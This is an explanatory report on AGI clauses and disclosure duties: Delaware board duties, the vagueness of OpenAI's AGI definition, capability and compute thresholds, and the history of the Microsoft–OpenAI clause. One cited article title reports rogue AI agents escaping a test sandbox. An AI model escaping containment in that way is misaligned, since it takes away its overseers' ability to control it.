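# AGI clauses and the duty to disclose: what an AI company's board must tell, and to whom

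## The documents, the people and the parts of an AGI clause

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Several companies set out to build it, and some wrote it into their missions and contracts, where a loose idea has to work as a legal term. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) presents this definition alongside the company's later contracts.

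An AGI clause is a term in a contract or company document under which reaching AGI changes someone's rights or duties. The best-known one would have cut off Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, but the two companies dropped it in April 2026. OpenAI still describes its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, so it presumably should recognize when AGI has been reached.

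A company that develops AGI isn't necessarily required to tell anyone. The first to know will almost certainly be employees, then the chief executive, then the board of directors. The board can have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet for a while, because a partner might lose a licence or buyers of the company's shares might want to renegotiate. Whether the law allows this silence depends on some fairly ordinary points about how companies work.

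### Boards, stockholders, nonprofits and public benefit corporations

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who put money into it. Its stockholders own shares, which usually carry votes and a claim on profits. The board of directors, not the stockholders, runs the business under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Founders file the certificate with the state to create the corporation, and it binds the directors. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, to do the daily work. Stockholders' main power is over who sits on the board, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director with or without a reason.

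Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation and not letting personal interests interfere. Care means making informed decisions. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors need to read only what is material to a decision, but should read it critically. A judge will normally intervene over a lapse of care only if it amounts to gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do.

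A nonprofit has no owners to share its profits, so it must spend what it earns on its stated purpose. Where that purpose is charitable, the state's attorney general can enforce it on the public's behalf. A nonprofit can also control a business. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, held 26% of the shares in the for-profit OpenAI Group when the current structure took effect in October 2025, but it appoints all of the company's directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

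OpenAI Group and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are both public benefit corporations. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its certificate. Anthropic's stated benefit, which its *Form S-1* (2026) reproduces for prospective investors, is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". It does not mention AGI, so it contains no milestone to reach. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the company must give its stockholders a statement on the public benefit at least once every two years, which is too seldom to help anyone who needs prompt news.

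### Why Delaware law comes up so often

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to dealings among a corporation, its directors, its officers and its stockholders, wherever its offices are. The Harvard Law Review note *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026) recounts that courts first articulated the rule in the 1860s and that its main attraction is simplicity, since each company has only one set of rules for its internal governance.

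Delaware supplies those rules for many American companies. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics* reports more than 2.28 million entities registered there, including over two-thirds of the Fortune 500, and nearly 70% of American companies that first sold shares to the public in 2025 chose the state. Part of the appeal is the Court of Chancery, where seven specialist judges decide company disputes without juries and give written reasons, so lawyers have decades of rulings to consult. Some AI developers are incorporated elsewhere, including SpaceX, which has merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI and gives Texas as its state of incorporation in its *Form S-1* (2026).

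The doctrine covers only relationships inside the corporation. Open Casebook's *Choice of Entity* says that contracts, injuries to outsiders and taxes fall under other law, generally that of the place where the activity happens. Federal law governs the sale of shares. *Dormancy and Delaware* describes the result as regulation split among the federal government, the states where a company operates and the state that chartered it, and argues that recent Supreme Court decisions may give the operating states a larger role. The same news about an AI system can therefore fall under Delaware law on what directors owe their stockholders, federal law on what a buyer of shares should have been told, and California law on what the company must report to a safety regulator.

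### Where a promise about AGI can stand

A sentence about AGI can have almost no legal force or a great deal of it, depending on the document that holds it. From weakest to strongest, roughly:

1. A published statement, such as a blog post or a set of principles. The company wrote it alone and can rewrite it alone. Readers may rely on it, but a reader who merely feels let down usually has no claim.
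2. A company policy. Managers or the board adopt it, and employees who ignore it can lose their jobs. The people who adopted it can normally amend it as well, sometimes in an afternoon.
3. A contract. Now someone outside the company can go to court. The weakness is that the parties can agree to change it, whatever anyone else hoped to get from it, and Microsoft and OpenAI did exactly that with their AGI clause.
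4. The certificate of incorporation. A director's duty of loyalty starts with keeping the corporation within its certificate. Amending it ordinarily takes a board resolution and a stockholder vote, plus a filing with the state.
5. An agreement with an attorney general. OpenAI signed one with California's on 27 October 2025, while reorganising. One of its terms, as reported in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, is that the head of the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the whole group, must sit on the nonprofit's board and stay off the company's.
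6. A statute. It binds companies that never agreed to it, and only a legislature can repeal it.

This order is a rule of thumb based on how hard it is for a company to get out of the promise. An agreement with an attorney general resembles a contract in form, but it ranks higher because the other party is a public official who can enforce it and has no commercial reason to settle for a better price. A precise promise can be more useful than a vague one in a higher-ranked document. A contract that requires written notice within two days, for example, does more for the person owed that notice than a certificate that commits the company to the good of humanity. A strong document can also give force to a weak one, for instance when a statute obliges a company to follow its published safety policy, or when a published statement misleads people into buying shares.

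The word "charter" can refer to two items on the list. Lawyers use it for the certificate of incorporation, as does the State of Delaware in its account of directors' duties. The cover of every registration statement for a share offering also has a line for the company's exact name "as specified in its charter". The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018 and never filed with a state to create a corporation. A complaint that OpenAI has "broken its charter" may therefore concern the certificate, which binds its directors, or the principles on its website. The names "certificate of incorporation" and "OpenAI Charter" avoid the ambiguity.

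### Five elements of a clause

Suppose an AI company licenses its technology to a business partner, and the contract contains this sentence: "The licence ends when the board determines, using the evaluations in Schedule A, that the company has built AGI as this agreement defines it." The sentence has four of the five elements that an AGI clause needs to work for everyone it affects.

| Element | What it settles | In the sample clause |
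|---|---|---|
| Milestone | What has to happen | The company builds AGI, as the contract defines it |
| Decider | Whose decision counts | The board |
| Test | What evidence the decider uses | The evaluations in Schedule A |
| Consequence | Whose rights or duties change | The partner's licence ends |
| Notice | Who must hear of it, and by when | Nothing |

The gap is easy to miss, since a drafter may assume that a change this large will announce itself. It need not. The board could vote on a Thursday and the partner could go on selling products for weeks under a licence that no longer exists. Or the board could simply put off the vote, knowing that the evaluations have come out above the line, and the partner would have no way to see that either. (Other parts of the contract, or the general law of contract, might help the partner. The clause itself does not.)

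The public terms of a real AGI clause left the same question open. Under the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, OpenAI would declare AGI, a panel of independent experts would verify the declaration, and some of Microsoft's rights would then end. None of the announcements Willison collects sets a deadline for OpenAI to declare AGI once it has reason to, or to warn Microsoft that a declaration is coming. The full contract may have dealt with this.

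### Finding out, deciding and telling

People who ask whether a company "has to disclose AGI" are often asking about three duties at once, and a company can have any one of them without the other two.

Directors may have a duty to find out how close the company's systems are to AGI. A board that has tied its mission to AGI and never asks is in a weak legal position, though how weak depends on the documents. Section 141 protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. That protection is considerable if researchers report that a system falls short of the definition, but much weaker if they report that it meets the definition and the board avoids reading the report.

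Another duty is to decide formally, or make what lawyers would call a determination. Whoever the document names must make it. If that is the board, a majority of the directors present at a proper meeting can do so, or all of the directors can consent in writing without meeting. One director's private conviction does not count, however well founded, and neither does a remark to reporters. For example, no determination took place when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange from the trade publication The New Stack.

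The duty to tell others can depend on what the board knows or on what it decides. If a contract requires notice only after the board makes a determination, it can stay silent by not voting. A rule that depends on facts is harder to avoid. Securities law, for example, deals with material facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and a test result can be material whether or not any board has voted on what to call it.

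### One week in December

This report applies each source of duty to the same invented company, a Delaware public benefit corporation headquartered in California. A nonprofit parent controls the company and appoints its directors. The company has its own definition of AGI, and its main business partner holds a licence containing the sample clause above. Its chief executive sits on the board, as those of OpenAI and Anthropic do.

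- On Monday 14 December 2026 the head of research tells the chief executive that an unreleased system meets the company's AGI definition.
- On Thursday 17 December the board meets.
- On Friday 18 December a sale of new shares closes, which is to say that the buyers pay and receive their stock. They agreed the price before Monday.

A gap between pricing and closing is normal. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it set the price at $83 on the 18th and expected to close on the 20th (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* puts the sale at $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026). News that arrives during such a gap can be worth a lot of money to one side.

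In the example, a well-placed employee believes on Monday that the system is AGI, but nobody has established this and the employee could be wrong. Only one director knows of the claim. The board doesn't have to wait until Thursday to meet, because Delaware law lets directors meet by telephone, so a chief executive who waits three days has probably chosen to. The definition of AGI might be in a blog post, in the certificate or only in the licence, and where it is changes the answer for almost everybody with an interest in it.

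Several parties have a claim to be told that a company has reached AGI. The other directors have the clearest claim, because they cannot oversee the company without knowing the most important fact about it. The nonprofit parent may have powers it cannot use unless it knows. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, OpenAI's parent has the power to halt the release of a model. A parent may find out informally anyway if the same people sit on both boards, as nearly all of OpenAI's directors did just after its reorganisation.

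Existing stockholders will want to know what their shares are worth and whether the company is about to sell new ones too cheaply. Incoming investors may worry about overpaying, or about whether the news will make them a fortune or end the partner's licence and the income that came with it. The partner needs to know whether it can still sell its products. Regulators may want to examine the system before its release, and the attorney general may want to know whether the nonprofit is still serving its purpose.

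The public has the weakest legal position of all, although these companies wrote their missions in its name. Under Delaware's statute, naming a public benefit in a company's certificate does not by itself give the directors a duty to any of the people meant to receive it.

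## Defining AGI so that a duty can depend on it

In the running case, everyone with a claim to be told depends on the head of research's judgement that the unreleased system meets the company's definition of AGI. Suppose the company copied OpenAI's 2018 wording, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September, Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, still gave this as OpenAI's "long sought goal". The wording works well enough as a goal, but as a condition that ends a licence or starts a deadline, it leaves the board with at least half a dozen choices, which two honest directors could make differently.

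### The 2018 wording, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" presumably rules out a tool that a person has to steer at every step, but it doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough. A system might work alone for a week on a goal that a manager has set, or it might choose its own goals. "Systems" is also vague, since it could mean a single model, or a model plus the software around it and several hundred copies working together. The surrounding software can change a result a great deal. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, with an enhanced set of tools and 66% with the test's standard set.

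A definition of AGI that uses the phrase "outperform humans" needs to specify which humans. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) points out that such definitions could refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average of all humanity. An average of all humanity is a very low bar for skilled work, since hardly anyone can draft a patent or rewire a house. The average among people who do the job for a living is much higher.

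It also isn't clear what the system has to be better at. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviewed the early AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who found that Astra did only things he could do himself, but faster. Goertzel thought the model still lacked a creative spark, but an employer might well call the greater speed outperforming.

Small changes in wording can make a definition of AGI easier or harder to meet, and people make them without noticing. Forlini paraphrases OpenAI's definition as a system that can do "all economically valuable work as well as or better than humans". "All" is much harder to satisfy than OpenAI's "most", while "as well as" is easier than its "outperform". Google's definition, which Fletcher and Vu Khan reproduce, is "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". It requires only that AI match humans and leaves out manual work,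 so a system could meet Google's definition but not OpenAI's.

"Most economically valuable work" probably causes the most trouble. "Most" suggests more than half, but it is unclear whether that means half of jobs, tasks, hours or wages. The 2018 wording does not exclude physical work, yet a board that counted only work done on a computer would reach the milestone far sooner. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, objects that the phrase contains a value judgement, because what counts as valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. For example, a measure based on wages gives no weight to unpaid care for a relative at home.

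The total also shifts over time. If AI makes translation nearly free, wages for translation will fall, and translation will become a smaller share of valuable work because machines are good at it. A drafter can prevent this by tying the definition to the work of a fixed year. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites one such threshold from forecasting research, the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers have adopted the technology.

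Finally, OpenAI's wording has no condition about release. If an internal system counts, a company can reach AGI while only its own employees can check. If only a released system counts, outsiders can run their own tests, but the board can choose when the milestone is reached by choosing the launch date. A partner or regulator who wants early warning needs internal systems to count, while a judge who wants evidence would probably prefer to count only released ones.

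### One system, several answers

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on these choices. A country's wages total 100, with 45 paid for work done on a computer and 55 for work that needs a body. The company's system can do none of the physical work. Weighted by wages, it beats typical workers on 70% of computer work and the best workers on 40%. "Most" means more than half.

| Work that counts | Humans to beat | Calculation | Result | AGI? |
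|---|---|---|---|---|
| All work | Typical workers | 70% of 45, out of 100 | 31.5% | No |
| Computer work only | Typical workers | 70% of 45, out of 45 | 70% | Yes |
| Computer work only | Best workers | 40% of 45, out of 45 | 40% | No |
| All work | Best workers | 40% of 45, out of 100 | 18% | No |

The head of research could be using the second row and a sceptical director the first, even if they agree about what the system can do.

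If all work counts, progress at computer work alone could never meet the definition in this country. A system that did computer work perfectly would reach only 45%, so the company could truthfully deny having AGI even if its software outperformed every office worker there. In a country where computer work earned 75 of the 100, the original system would meet the definition with 52.5%.

Counting people instead of wages can reverse the answer again. Suppose 15 people do computer work and earn 45 in total, of which the six in better-paid jobs earn 31.5. If the system beats typical workers in only those better-paid jobs, it does so in jobs that account for 70% of the wages but only 40% of the workers.

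Some definitions settle more of this in advance. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes an Economic Turing Test, which Fletcher and Vu Khan describe. An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without learning that it is an AI, and transformative AI arrives when AI can pass for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. This definition fixes the share of jobs, how they are weighted and the standard AI must meet, which is being good enough to hire. It leaves open whether jobs that need a body count toward the total, and a company could hardly run the test honestly, since employers must not know that they are hiring an AI.

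### How one framework grades OpenAI's definition

Aguilera Briones offers a more systematic way to find such gaps, the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI). It assesses existing definitions only on whether independent, competent evaluators could use them to settle whether a given system qualifies. It grades each definition low, partial or high on five criteria and deliberately produces no total score. OpenAI's wording gets "partial" on all five.

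| Criterion | Question | Gap in OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Could the definition become a test whose result competent people would accept? | No boundary around the occupations, and no rule on whether ability or actual adoption counts |
| Generality | Must the system succeed across different fields, fixed beforehand? | Whoever applies the definition can select the occupations |
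| Explicitness on autonomy | Is it clear whether the system has to act on its own? | "Highly autonomous" comes with no condition that anyone could verify |
| Reference standard | Whom or what must the system beat? | Human workers, but at no stated level of skill, cost or quality |
| Procedural stability | Would the rule mean the same thing in later years? | No record governs how the mix of occupations changes |

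For a legal duty, "partial" may be more serious than it sounds, because a board that would rather not decide needs only one gap to argue about.

Two of the other definitions in the paper do better, with three high grades each. One requires an AI to match a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability, as measured by adapted versions of psychologists' tests for people. The other, by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning unfamiliar tasks, which the ARC-AGI tests measure. Both are easier to judge than OpenAI's definition, but neither measures work, which is the subject of OpenAI's definition and is likely to matter to a business partner.

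A well-defined test also may not settle whether a model is AGI. Information Age reports that after Astra's near-perfect score, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, called the model meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

DAF-AGI treats power over the definition separately, in an audit without grades. It records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. OpenAI wrote its own definition and can revise it internally, by a procedure it has not disclosed. The audit finds no one assigned to certify AGI and no outside check. (The expert panel of October 2025 belonged to the Microsoft contract.)

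Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. That is a good reason to be suspicious of these definitions, but it doesn't show whether a company will prefer to announce AGI or defer the announcement. Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI has an interest in both, since announcing AGI can help it raise money and deferring can limit its exposure to regulators and contract terms.

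The framework is largely untested. Its author chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned every grade, and concedes that nobody has yet checked whether other evaluators would reach the same results. But the gaps it identifies in OpenAI's wording are clear without the grades.

The choice of purpose is more open to argument. The criteria suit a yes-or-no public verdict, and Aguilera Briones accepts that a definition meant to trigger protective action early could reasonably tolerate false alarms. A duty to tell is often closer to that second purpose. If the company privately warns its partner that it may have reached AGI and is wrong, the cost is some worry and a few meetings. If it wrongly ends the licence, the partner loses a business. A milestone that is too rough to take away anyone's rights may therefore be good enough to require a letter. (A mistaken public announcement could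 do more harm, for instance to people trading the company's shares.)

### Milestones that are easier to judge

A contract or statute can avoid the word AGI and use something easier to measure. One of the simplest options is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a company's computers perform while training a model. An engineer can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second, the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice and the training time in seconds.

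OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for the main stage of Astra's training, according to Forlini. As a hypothetical example, 100,000 chips that could each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that rate for 90 days, would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. A duty to disclose set at 10²⁶ operations would apply from the 29th day, and the company could calculate that date before training began. The European Union already uses a compute threshold to determine when companies must notify it.

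A compute threshold is a weak test because it measures the effort that went into training a model rather than the model's ability. A company with better methods can build a stronger model with fewer operations, and one that wants to avoid the duty can stop just below the threshold. The better tools behind Astra's 99.9% would presumably barely change a count of training operations. Profit has a similar defect. The $100 billion profit test that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly once agreed on would have measured sales more than intelligence.

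Capability thresholds are closer to what people want to know. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that describe dangerous abilities and the precautions the company will take if a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, a model meets it if it can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

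Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level. During development, the company found that Astra's abilities could reach the threshold. It slowed the release to add safety testing, then announced the finding. It reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for selected partners, and the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks.

OpenAI made a formal finding about cyber capability in the same week that it declined to make one about AGI. The cyber threshold is far narrower. Nobody has to decide what share of the economy counts or which workers to compare, and a model clearly fails if it doesn't find the vulnerabilities. The framework also assigns the decision to someone. Aguilera Briones reports that the company's leadership makes the final decision, with advice from an internal safety group.

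OpenAI still had to judge what counted as "potentially" and "well-protected", and it was assessing its own product. Anthropic's equivalent policy adds risk reports, a public log of changes and a stated ambition to have outside reviewers, but Anthropic also certifies its own results. The Astra finding caused OpenAI some delay and limited what it could sell to most customers, so it is fairly good evidence that a company can make an inconvenient determination when a document sets out how. It is weaker evidence that a company would do so if it meant losing its largest contract.

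A threshold like this can't stand in for AGI by itself, because a model could break into well-defended networks and still be bad at bookkeeping. But deciding whether a milestone has been reached is much easier when the milestone is one ability rather than the ability to do most of the work in the economy.

### What OpenAI's leaders said in 2026

In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told TIME that he expected the company to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system that it would call AGI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). Because the forecast is about what OpenAI will call the system, the company could make it come true by using the word, or prevent it by avoiding the word, without changing the system. Altman also said that he expected Astra to invent things that matter, which he called "a very AGI-like thing", though OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI does not mention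 invention.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company was "80% of the way" to AGI, according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026). The definition doesn't supply a scale for that percentage. In the invented country above, a system that scores 31.5% against a bar of 50% is 63% of the way there, but the same system is well past the bar if only computer work counts.

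Altman also dismissed the question on the Sources podcast, quoted by Information Age, calling AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" before saying it was "sort of" here or "close, at least". He also said that a declaration of AGI wouldn't matter. His criticism of the definition is fair, but OpenAI's mission depends on the term. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that AGI is "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which he thinks needs to achieve it to keep raising money.

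On 3 September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further, telling reporters at the Astra briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. Axios reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler records that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". None of this was a formal declaration, as his "mission concept" reply confirmed.

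The evidence OpenAI published at the launch does not make the definition more precise. Besides the ARC-AGI-3 result, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. These scores are remarkable, but none measures a share of economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks for economic work was missing from the launch.

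If the definition covers only computer work and typical workers, Astra might meet it, since it operates ordinary software, often faster than any person. If all physical work counts, Astra very probably doesn't meet it. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the answer under either reading, because the company hasn't published the figures.

Outside opinion was just as divided. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Walsh was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Musser found researchers who disagree by years about when AGI arrives. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks it came with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks it has not come,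 because a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models consume. Better test results would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what to test.

On 17 September, two weeks after the launch, Musser still said OpenAI's position was that AGI "may have arrived or become imminent". That position is not a determination, and it would not start a deadline in any competently drafted contract.

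The chief executive in the running case is in a similar position on Monday 14 December. The head of research has reported a conclusion, and the board will need to know the interpretation of AGI behind it: which workers the system beat, at which work, how the researchers weighted that work, and what tools the system had. The licence is more precise than the mission because its Schedule A names the evaluations to use. On Thursday the directors could find that the system has passed those evaluations, and end the licence, while still disagreeing about whether it is the AGI that the company's mission describes.

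## AGI as a trigger in the Microsoft and Amazon contracts

In the running case, the partner's contract has a single AGI clause, which the board applies. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote theirs several times before dropping it in April 2026. Some versions are known from the companies' announcements, and others mainly from press reports and court exhibits.

| Terms | Milestone | Decider | Consequence | Notice to Microsoft |
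|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | The OpenAI Charter's definition, almost word for word | OpenAI's board | AGI falls outside Microsoft's licence | None reported |
| "Sufficient AGI", as reported | Systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | OpenAI declares, Microsoft signs off | OpenAI may license all its technology to other cloud companies | Unavoidable, since Microsoft has to sign off |
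| October 2025 | AGI, under a definition the companies did not announce | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Microsoft's research rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue end | None announced |
| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Payments run through 2030 and the licence through 2032 | Not needed |

### The 2019 licence

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal did not cover AGI itself, and Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

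The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. It runs to 36 pages. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter has "systems" where the contract has "a system", and the singular could matter. Read strictly, it requires one system to do most valuable work, while under the Charter a collection of specialised systems might qualify together. (Many contracts provide that the singular includes the plural, which would remove the difference.)

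OpenAI's board decided whether AGI had been reached. GeekWire, whose reporter went through more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, found that a declaration by the board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Willison describes a harsher result, in which the declaration would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. GeekWire's version fits the phrase "pre-AGI technologies" better, because under it Microsoft would have kept what it had licensed before AGI.

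Some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". But according to Futurism's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, the company accepted it because it was so far behind on AI. In a June 2019 email that supports this account, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he studied Google's lead in training models.

Microsoft had few ways to see an AGI declaration coming. Fortune reported in 2019 that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit but had not taken it, and it still had no seat in November 2023. When the board dismissed Sam Altman that month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of it 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

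The directors were not always well informed either, and a clause that leaves the AGI decision to them works only if someone tells them what the company has built. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned from screenshots on social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, according to testimony GeekWire cites. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

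### The $100 billion test

Later terms added a profit threshold to the definition. The Information reported in December 2024, as quoted by Willison, that under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given investors.

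The figure makes more sense given how OpenAI was then organised. It ran its business through a "capped-profit" company, which limited how much investors could ever earn. The test was therefore whether OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay the early investors everything they were owed. Microsoft would lose its privileges roughly when it had no more profit to collect. That is a reasonable commercial bargain, although the limits were generous. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies".

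Evidence from the trial makes the reported $100 billion total plausible. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes Microsoft planning papers from early 2023, by which time the company had invested about $13 billion. A $92 billion target for the largest investor is consistent with the reported total, although Microsoft wasn't necessarily entitled to the amount it targeted.

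The reported test required only that the systems be able to generate the profits, so someone would have had to make a forecast. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. A test based on profits already earned would have taken many years to meet, but a sufficiently optimistic forecast could have satisfied the reported test much sooner.

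The reports disagree about whether this test replaced the board's judgement. The Information describes one definition with a profit condition. *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes two levels. OpenAI could declare AGI, and it could also declare a higher level, "sufficient AGI", once its systems could generate the profits Microsoft was due. Microsoft had to approve the higher level, after which OpenAI could sell or license all its technology through other cloud providers.

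The account with two levels of AGI is probably right. GeekWire found that, under the terms in force before October 2025, a board declaration could still have cut Microsoft off, which would be odd if AGI already required $100 billion. The two-level account also explains why Microsoft still wanted to remove the clause. The sign-off protected Microsoft against a premature claim of sufficient AGI and guaranteed that it would hear of one, but Microsoft had no such protection for ordinary AGI.

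The Wall Street Journal's sources said the contract barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own until 2030. An ordinary declaration of AGI could therefore have left Microsoft without OpenAI's AGI and without permission to build a replacement.

### The expert panel of October 2025

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation. GeekWire explains that the 2019 investment had given Microsoft approval rights over changes to the company's structure, and a financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. Microsoft was therefore in a strong position to ask for a better AGI clause.

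It got one. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with others. The announcement attached different consequences to different moments:

| Right or restriction | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | After 2032, with or without AGI |
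| Microsoft's rights to research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to the technology, and its cloud service's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers | At "AGI", with no indication whether declaration or verification counted |
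| Compute limits on models Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI | When OpenAI declared AGI |

Microsoft's research rights included models intended only for internal use, so it had a legal interest in systems that outsiders could not test, like the unreleased one in the running case. The announcement does not mention any right to see how those systems scored.

The companies did not name the panel's members, disclose its criteria or explain what they meant by AGI, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out. OpenAI declined to tell The Verge how the experts would be chosen, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. The companies may have meant the 2019 definition, but that was not yet public either.

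On 27 February 2026, as investors were asking what OpenAI's new partnerships meant for its partnership with Microsoft, the two companies said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). This presumably reassured Microsoft's stockholders, but the companies had never shown the public the definition.

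### Declaring early, late or never

OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early. It was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* notes that these payments would essentially stop if AGI occurred. GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion, so the payments would have been around $4 billion a year and rising. Under the earlier terms, a declaration would also have denied Microsoft OpenAI's best future models.

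OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Futurism. Programming is far from being most of the economy's valuable work, so the claim would have been a stretch under the 2019 definition, and Microsoft could have sued. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power and for approval of its restructuring. The threat of a declaration was probably more useful to OpenAI in negotiations than a declaration would have been.

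OpenAI also had reasons to wait before declaring AGI. A declaration would have lifted the compute limits on Microsoft's own attempts to build AGI with OpenAI's technology. This mattered little at first, because the limits were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, but it would have mattered more as training runs grew. A rejection by the panel would have embarrassed a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Announcing AGI would also have invited closer scrutiny from regulators.

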